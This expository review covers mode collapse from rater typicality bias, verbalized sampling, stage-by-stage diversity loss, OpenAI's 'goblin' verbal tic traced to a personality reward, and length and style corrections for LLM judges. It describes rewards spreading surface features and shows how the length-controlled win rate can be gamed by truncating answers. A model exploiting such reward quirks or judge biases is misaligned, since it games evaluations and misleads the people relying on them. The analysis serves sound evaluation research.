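Suppose three answers are equally useful and the base model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The usefulness factor is the same for all three, so it cancels out. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The third answer's probability falls from 20% to 5%, even though it is as useful as the other two.

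Usefulness can outweigh typicality. To become as common as the first answer, the third would need a usefulness advantage of about 0.27, compared with 0.09 if raters had no typicality bias. An advantage of 1, enough to win 73% of comparisons, would multiply its odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and make it by far the most common answer. Typicality therefore matters most when answers are about equally useful, as they often are when someone asks for a joke or a story without saying what kind. The strength of the bias, α, is the same for every prompt.

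The reference is usually a supervised fine-tuned model, not the base model. The policy then starts from the range of answers left after fine-tuning, and the bias adds a further factor of π_base^(α/β).

### The estimate from human ratings

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used ratings from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 contractors had rated each answer on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that uses the difference in predictability between the two answers to predict which one raters found more helpful.

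The estimate of α was 0.57 with predictability measured using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was more predictable by one standard deviation, about 0.6 nats per token, had a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. A fit to all 28,283 pairs, with correctness as a second predictor, gave estimates of 0.46 for Llama and 0.49 for GLM.

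These values can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the fit uses the average log-probability per token and the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. In a 100-token answer, one extra nat in total raises the average by only 0.01, so an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, γ is then about 1.06, and the probabilities of three tied answers of that length would go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 51%, 30% and 19%, roughly the effect of lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.95. If the same α applied to much shorter texts, γ would be about 1.3 for a 20-token joke and 6.7 for a one-token answer. The ratings therefore support a positive α, but they don't show that it is large enough to make long answers collapse.

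Zhang and colleagues also tested four other preference collections with five base models. The base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the answers were not matched on correctness and GPT-4 supplied the labels for one of the collections.

### What else predictable text may have going for it

Part of the estimated α may be a reasonable preference for clear writing, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and a muddled sentence is usually hard to predict. HelpSteer has a separate rating, coherence, for consistency and clarity of expression. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63, compared with 0.85 for correctness, but the fit to the matched pairs doesn't include it.

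Wang and colleagues used low perplexity under a base model as an automatic measure of coherence, after checking that it could distinguish intact text from shuffled text. Low perplexity therefore counts as a merit in one paper and a bias in the other. The sampling method adds to the problem. All four answers to each prompt came from one model that sampled with some randomness, so an answer may be improbable because an unlucky word made the text after it worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini had the same difficulty when they tried to make stories less predictable without making them worse.

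Researchers could run a better test by adding the differences in HelpSteer's coherence, complexity and verbosity ratings to the regression and seeing how far α falls. If α stayed near 0.57, clarity and length would be poor explanations. A large fall would be harder to interpret, because familiar wording may itself lead raters to score coherence higher.

The derivation holds whatever the reason for the preference. If raters reward predictable text because it is clearer, a policy trained on their ratings will still move towards it. But clarity should stop affecting ratings once all the candidate answers are clear, whereas raters with a taste for typical text would still favour the more typical answers.

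HelpSteer also provides little evidence about thin context. Its prompts average about 2,500 characters, because many include a text to summarise or rewrite, so the raters knew far more about the task than someone comparing two replies to "Tell me a story". Estimating α separately for detailed and vague prompts would show whether the bias itself grows when context is thin, but nobody has done this yet.

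### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five, each with its probability, and picks one at random. In a variant, the user asks only for answers with a probability below a limit such as 0.10. Lower limits produce more varied answers.

They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to each request. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke. A request for a list gets several jokes but no indication of how common each should be. When the request is for jokes with probabilities, the most typical reply is a whole distribution, which may resemble the one the base model learned. They prove that the two distributions can match, assuming the model writes down accurate probabilities. In one encouraging check, Claude 4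 Sonnet gave probabilities for the names of US states, and the average over ten trials was close to how often each name appears in a large collection of pretraining text. When asked directly for a state, the model kept returning a few names, such as California and Texas.

For poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. Diversity here is 1 minus the average similarity between answers, computed from numerical representations of their meaning. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

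| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes, while asking for probabilities produced most of the gain for poems and stories.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge, rated the poems about equal in quality with and without the method. If it favours predictable text, it may have underrated the more varied poems. Smaller models gained less diversity and sometimes wrote worse answers. Generating several candidates to use one also takes more time and money.

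The method's success doesn't show that typicality bias caused the collapse. A prompt that draws out a wider range of answers could work just as well if something else had narrowed the range.

### Diversity lost before preference training

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss came before the model had trained on any ranked pairs. Verbalized sampling kept the final score at about 30%. Typicality bias in preference data can't directly explain the earlier loss, although the example answers used for fine-tuning may come from models that preference training had already narrowed. Zhang and colleagues present the bias as one cause among several.

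Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three lines of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all built from the same base model, on 15 tasks. The Think line was trained on reasoning examples written by two other models, the Instruct line was trained on a broader mixture, and the RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

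| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The stage that reduces diversity the most therefore seems to depend on the training data. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, and its own fine-tuning restored some of the diversity that Think had lost.

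In another model, Zephyr, the loss of variety was split more evenly between the two training stages. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared three versions of Zephyr by sampling ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouping similar ones. The average number of groups per question was 9.3 for the base model, 8.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.0 after preference training. The share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 0% to 1.5% and then 4%. The paper calls preference training the main driver because of the rise from 1.5% to 4%, but the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at both stages.

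Some of the lost diversity is of no value to the user. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems, where much of the base model's variety came from mistakes. On story prompts, the Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of their diversity, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

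The result also depends on how diversity is measured. On those story prompts, the Think model's outputs became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted only differences that matter for the task and found that this kind of diversity held steady or rose during preference training. However, it started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already fine-tuned and preference-trained.

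### Narrowing without a taste for the typical

Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured the average similarity between two independent answers to the same prompt, then divided the model's figure by the human figure. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than theirs.

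Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models already trained to follow instructions. On survey questions, three of the four started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. They also prove that a model that imitates its target closely enough must have nearly the same diversity. The narrowing in Tulu and Olmo may therefore come from narrow examples, or too few of them, rather than from supervised fine-tuning itself.

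Preference training can concentrate a policy even when α is zero. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e^2, or about 7.4, whether the gap reflects real usefulness or an error in the reward model. If two correct answers get the same reward, the best policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions, so the rarer one stays rare. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that weak penalties and equal rewards, both common in practice, tend to make the training target itself concentrated.

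In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trace the problem to how instruction-tuned models produce a single answer. They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases. When asked to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time, yet it stated the correct split when asked to describe the distribution.

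Typicality bias could produce a similar failure, since a γ of 7 turns probabilities of 70% and 30% into 99.7% and 0.3%. But the gap between what a model should sample and what it does sample also grew in Mistral-7B, whose developer describes its tuning as supervised, without human preference data. Jang and colleagues measured this gap as the share of probability in the wrong place, averaged over five simple distributions. It rose from 0.20 in Mistral's base model to 0.45 in the tuned version. In OLMo-2, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The gap can therefore grow without preference training, although preference training widens it further.

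This result suggests another reason verbalized sampling works. Asking a model for answers with their probabilities turns a sampling task into a description task, and these models are much better at description. On 100 opinion questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between verbalized sampling and a plain request to describe how the public would answer.

### Elias, Mara and Elara

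Repeated names in fiction make the narrowing easy to see. Zhang and colleagues asked for a story that opens with the words "Without a goodbye". The three direct answers they print all begin with a woman called Elara vanishing from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as bare as "Write a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%, and just over half had a lighthouse. At least one of 11 such words appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

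These names are not typical of human writing. Elias is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, and it is also rare in the web fiction used to pretrain OLMo 3, one of the four models. Sharpening the base model's habits should favour names that are common in such text, so the simplest version of the typicality argument fits these results badly. Sharpening could still explain the names, because Hamilton and Mimno didn't measure which names a base model would choose after the same prompts.

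The names are more common in the data used after pretraining, though still unusual there. Of the 78,958 stories OLMo 3 saw in that data, 3,053 contained one of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% among the preferred answers in preference training and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but did not test, that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which appear in many of the other stories, and towards the few safe stories that remain.

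Sharpening could also amplify the effect of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made Elias twice as likely as the next name, a later stage that cubed the probabilities would make it eight times as likely. Researchers could test whether preference data favours the names by comparing how often they occur in preferred and rejected stories.

Telling a model to avoid its most common names mostly changes which names it repeats. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. Banning each model's 20 most common names lowered this to about 1.6%, but other names became common, such as Hemlock in stories by Gemma. Models also began to invent names. In English, the share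 of characters whose first name appears in official US records fell from 52% to 20%.

Verbalized sampling did better, cutting repetition by 89% on average. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names, then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. When models filled in the blanks later without probabilities, Elara was still the most common name for 8 of 19 models. Combining verbalized sampling with a running count used to reject overused names brought the total reduction to 95%, with 0.4% of pairs sharing a name. Part of that improvement came from the models adding surnames far more often under this method, so two characters called Kaelen could count as different. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared first names only, 1.0% of pairs matched.

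## The goblin habit in OpenAI's models

Nobody has fully explained why names such as Elias and Elara recur in model-written fiction, but OpenAI traced a similar habit to its source. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this mainly to a reward meant to make one version of ChatGPT sound nerdy. The account is short and omits most of the numbers, but it describes how a reward introduced a surface feature into models that people use every day.

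### How OpenAI traced the word

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

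OpenAI does not report the starting rates. If "goblin" had appeared in 4 answers out of every 10,000, a rise of 175% would bring it to 11, a change most users would never notice. The company saw no cause for alarm at the time.

The habit was harder to miss in GPT-5.4. In March 2026, someone asked in a thread on the forum Hacker News, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* OpenAI looked again and found that the word "goblin" was especially common among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

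Instructions like these could make models mention goblins on their own, regardless of training. But mentions seemed to grow from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the reinforcement learning that teaches its models to adopt personalities. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that models had written during this training. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks may both prompt mentions of creatures and earn higher scores for other reasons.

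The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out by giving higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the words made no difference. OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If the datasets are independent, chance would produce a result at least that strong only about 1% of the time for any one reward. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much the creature words raised an answer's score.

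### The word or the style around it

The comparison held the task fixed but not the rest of the answer. An answer with a goblin in it probably has more jokes and livelier images than one without, so a reward for playfulness alone could have produced the same result. OpenAI describes the cause as high rewards for creature metaphors. A more direct test would be to score a counterfactual pair, such as an answer with a goblin and the same answer with an equally playful image in its place, but OpenAI reports no such test.

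The habit could have grown either way. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive how any trait of a model's answers changes in one step of training. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Then

change in the share of answers with the trait = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with the trait gain probability on average. This formula is a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. The reward doesn't appear in it, so it doesn't matter why those answers gain probability.

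Suppose 1% of a model's playful answers mention a goblin, and one training step makes those answers 20% more likely because they are funnier. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, so the share mentioning a goblin rises from 1% to 1.2%. If no answer mentioned a goblin to begin with, the covariance would be zero and the habit couldn't start this way.

Soubki and colleagues call this process trait hitchhiking. They first simulated it with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, not on the trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and less common when the correlation was negative.

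They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with someone's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. This is a less exact parallel to the goblin habit, because copying a suggestion that is often right helps earn the reward.

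The habit would be harder to repair if the word "goblin" merely accompanied a style that the reward favoured, because a reward with no preference for the word itself would still have spread it.

### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. It describes a loop that can carry a tic into other settings:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
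2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a tic, such as a goblin metaphor.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model samples during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to imitate the examples and produces the tic more readily.

After the fourth step, the tic can persist without the reward. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the whole example, including any goblin in it, whether or not the goblin contributed to the high score. OpenAI adds that a tic can also spread when developers reuse sampled answers as preference data.

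Some of the spread may have been more direct. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so a change that raises the reward with the instructions can also alter answers without them. The rates themselves could still have been far apart. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% of answers with the instructions would be the same proportional increase as a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% without them.

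Figures for the released models suggest that the habit spread less beyond the Nerdy personality. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" fell 3.2% under the default personality and rose 3,881.4% under Nerdy. These numbers aren't in the text of OpenAI's account, so they need some caution. If they are right, the increase users noticed in GPT-5.4 came almost entirely from Nerdy, and OpenAI's measurements during training don't describe what happened between those two releases.

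Even a slight preference could produce a fortyfold increase. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.37 is enough to do so in the best possible policy, and an answer with that advantage would win only 59% of comparisons. OpenAI hasn't published the settings it used, so this shows only that such an effect is possible.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) imitated the spread with small open models. They gave a model the opening of the Nerdy prompt, told it to mention a goblin, and had it answer ordinary requests. They then removed the goblin instruction and fine-tuned models on the answers, either with no added instructions or under a persona such as a playful mentor. The table shows how often the resulting models mentioned goblins.

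| Fine-tuning | Under the persona | Under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Without a persona | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a persona | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a persona, then under one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit that a model learned only under a persona hardly appeared under other instructions. When the model had first learned the habit without a persona, the rate under other instructions reached 68.0%, but much of that was already present before the persona training. The persona training raised the rate by about 22 points, while the same training on a fresh model raised it by at most 0.4 points. Earlier exposure therefore seems to make the habit spread further during later persona training.

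This may help explain why OpenAI's goblin habit didn't stay within the Nerdy personality, since its models were already mentioning goblins more often by GPT-5.1. But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning with a goblin in every example, whereas OpenAI's models learned to mention goblins occasionally through reinforcement learning.

### What the fixes could not undo

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking. This removed the instructions that had prompted most of the goblin mentions, but it didn't change what the model had learned, and a third of all mentions had come from answers that didn't use Nerdy.

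OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. The model's supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did.

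Filtering by word is also imprecise. A filter can miss creatures that nobody has listed and remove examples where an animal belongs. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most common character names, models began to repeat other names, and something similar could happen with creatures.

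For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, the other listed creatures or animals in general "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Willison, 2026). The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. It can suppress the habit only where it is present, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena comparisons, used no such instruction and reported a rise in creature words in its own traffic, as quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*.

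Zhao and colleagues tested a way to keep a habit trained under one instruction from spreading to others. During training, they penalised the model for departing from its original answers when it had no added instructions. In one test, they trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that instruction and 39.4% under other instructions. With the penalty, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%. This method preserves whatever the original model does, so it wouldn't remove goblins already part of the model's default style.

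OpenAI doesn't report how common goblins were in models trained after it changed the reward and the data. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues still found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models. It is therefore unclear how well the filtering worked.

### A rare word as a sign of playfulness

A plausible explanation for this habit is that "goblin" stood in for playful language, which the published part of the Nerdy prompt asks for but doesn't define. A creature metaphor is easily recognised as playful and fits almost any subject, so a model can add one without making the rest of the answer wittier. A preference for common words, like the one suggested by the one-word tests of reward models, can't explain the habit, because "goblin" is a rare word.

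OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm this. It doesn't explain why creature words scored well, or whether the reward came from a trained reward model or from a judge following written criteria. A reward model may have learned the preference from its labels, while a judge may have relied on its own associations with nerdy writing. A clearer description of the style might have helped the judge but would have done little about biased labels.

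Users offered several theories about where the goblin habit came from. One commenter in the Hacker News thread said that engineers often explain messy systems with metaphors such as "gremlins in the machine". Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blog, had seen the habit in ChatGPT since GPT-4o and compared it to humour on Tumblr, where people call themselves goblins. OpenAI replies that a broad internet trend should have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This is a good reason to doubt that such a trend was the whole cause, but it could still have produced the first few mentions of goblins for the reward to favour.

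Asking a model directly about goblins is a poor test for the habit, because the habit occurs in metaphors, which one-word answers can't contain. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* took the results of such tests as evidence against a cause in preference training. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G, and it mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten when asked for its favourite word beginning with G and ending with N.

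*The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary from May 2026, argues that people noticed this habit only because it showed up as a single noun that anyone could search for. A reward that changed how a model frames ambiguous questions, or how confident it sounds, would leave no such word. The commentary also suggests that unnoticed cases are probably much more common than noticed ones, which is plausible but unmeasured. Automatic searches for unknown biases can propose features that nobody has thought to count, whereas OpenAI's investigation began with two words a researcher happened to notice.

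## Correcting judges for length and style

A developer who knows which surface feature an evaluator favours can estimate its effect on the verdicts and subtract it, or change the judging procedure so that the feature matters less. Neither approach gives the evaluator more facts about the user or a clearer rubric. Public leaderboards subtract the effect of length to stop models from climbing the ranking just by writing more.

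### Subtracting the effect of length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a change of prompt could easily shift the win rate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself, but it scored 64.3% when its prompt asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers.

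Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit this formula to the judge's choices:

log-odds that the model wins = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + difficulty term

The model term measures overall strength relative to the baseline, and the difficulty term lets that strength vary from prompt to prompt. The tanh function in the length term levels off at 1, so extra length has less and less effect. Dubois and colleagues estimate the weight on length, φ, separately for each model. They then set the length term to zero, predict the result for every prompt and average the predictions.

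Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning on some prompt, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and length contributes 0.30 of that. Removing length's contribution leaves 0.11, or a 53% chance.

After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The method worked less well for Claude 2.1, whose range narrowed only from 15 points to 12. On the leaderboard, one version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while a model whose answers were more than twice as long fell eight places.

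Correcting the judge for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The Arena ranking was not yet corrected for length, so the improvement suggests that the judge had favoured length more than the voters did. However, the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from a true 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the true rate.

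### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies the same idea to the votes on Chatbot Arena, so it corrects for the preferences of people instead of AI judges. It adds four style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for length, headers, bold text and lists. Each term depends on the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

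Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as seems likely, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. With all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

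Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and tone to the style controls. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell on the leaderboard, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes the negative answers' wins to requests such as "Roast me". In those cases the tone is part of what the user asked for, so treating it only as style would be a mistake.

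Arena still used this kind of regression in 2026. In March it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. When it added those votes to the rankings in May, it also added two terms to the formula, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left. The other corrects for an advantage that models have when they come from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. This advantage may not be purely a bias, since a reply that fits the earlier conversation may serve the user better. A separate leaderboard for agents, launched in June, measures behaviour such as file downloads and retries so that it doesn't depend on votes alone.

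### When longer answers are better

These corrections assume that the effect of length is separate from quality, but LMSYS points out that this isn't always true. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. If 0.20 of the 0.30 in the earlier calculation came from useful information, the fair win rate would be 58%, and the correction to 53% would remove credit for real quality along with the bias.

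*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes an answer's win in a comparison to two factors: desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Its experiments suggest that length affects verdicts by changing the information mass. How much of that information is useful depends on who is asking.

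*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that estimating the effect of length by regression requires both long and short answers from every model, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. If a model always writes more than the baseline, its corrected score is an extrapolation.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the target length of a small Llama model's responses, and the model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%. The paper argues that many queries have no well-defined expected length and proposes stating a length limit in the instruction.

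### Changing how the judge works

Regression corrects scores after the judge has given its verdicts. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested ways to improve the verdicts themselves, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The main comparison covers a plain prompt and four alternatives:

- **Both orders:** the judge compares the answers twice, with their positions swapped, and the result is a tie if the verdicts differ.
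- **Rubric:** the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict.
- **Reasoning:** the judge analyses the answers step by step first.
- **Combined:** the judge uses the rubric and reasoning together, in both orders.

Soumik also tried repeated runs of one judge, panels of different judges, reference answers and a fuller combination.

Soumik measured bias with pairs of answers in which neither should win. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the feature being tested minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference. When the two answers were identical, no judge's score for position exceeded 0.04, but this is an easy test because the matching texts are easy to detect. On ordinary pairs, judging each pair in both orders raised GPT-4o's ties from 4% to 21%, so order or chance had decided about a sixth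 of its verdicts.

Formatting had a much larger effect. The scores in favour of markdown (headers, bullet points and bold text) over plain prose with the same content were 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Reasoning lowered Gemini Pro's score to 0.60 and Claude's to 0.49. The combined method hardly changed Gemini Pro's score and raised Claude's to 0.73.

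Soumik and one other person then judged 30 of these pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points, and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. Gemini Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues liked structured answers far more than these two people did, so how much of the AI judges' preference counts as bias depends on the raters and the texts.

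### Padded and shortened answers

To separate length from completeness, Soumik used two sets of answer pairs. The first had 50 pairs, each with an original answer and a model's rewrite that elaborated on it without adding facts. The second had 25 pairs, each with a full answer of about 485 words and a version cut to about 182. The table shows the bias towards the longer answer in the first set under three methods, and how often each judge chose the full answer in the second set with the plain prompt.

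| Judge | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Combined | Chose the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |

With the plain prompt, Claude and GPT-4o showed no clear preference for elaboration but still rewarded completeness. For the other three, the second test can't distinguish a preference for completeness from a preference for length, because either one would favour the full answer.

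With only 50 pairs and few ties, a score has to be about 0.28 away from zero to be clearly more than chance. By that standard, only Gemini Pro and Llama clearly favour longer answers under the plain prompt. In 16 of the pairs, the elaborated version unintentionally came out shorter than the original. Soumik classified the versions by their actual length, so the longer answer in those pairs was the original rather than the padded one.

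The combined method increased the preference for length in four of the five judges. The rubric's score for completeness may have contributed, but reasoning alone had nearly the same effect on GPT-4o. No method reduced the preference consistently.

### Agreement with people

Soumik also measured the percentage of the judges' verdicts that matched reference verdicts on two public benchmarks. MT-Bench has ordinary questions with human votes, and 24% of the votes in the sample of 400 pairs are ties. LLMBar has pairs of answers in which one is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

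| Judge | Benchmark | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| | LLMBar | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| | LLMBar | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
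| | LLMBar | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| | LLMBar | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
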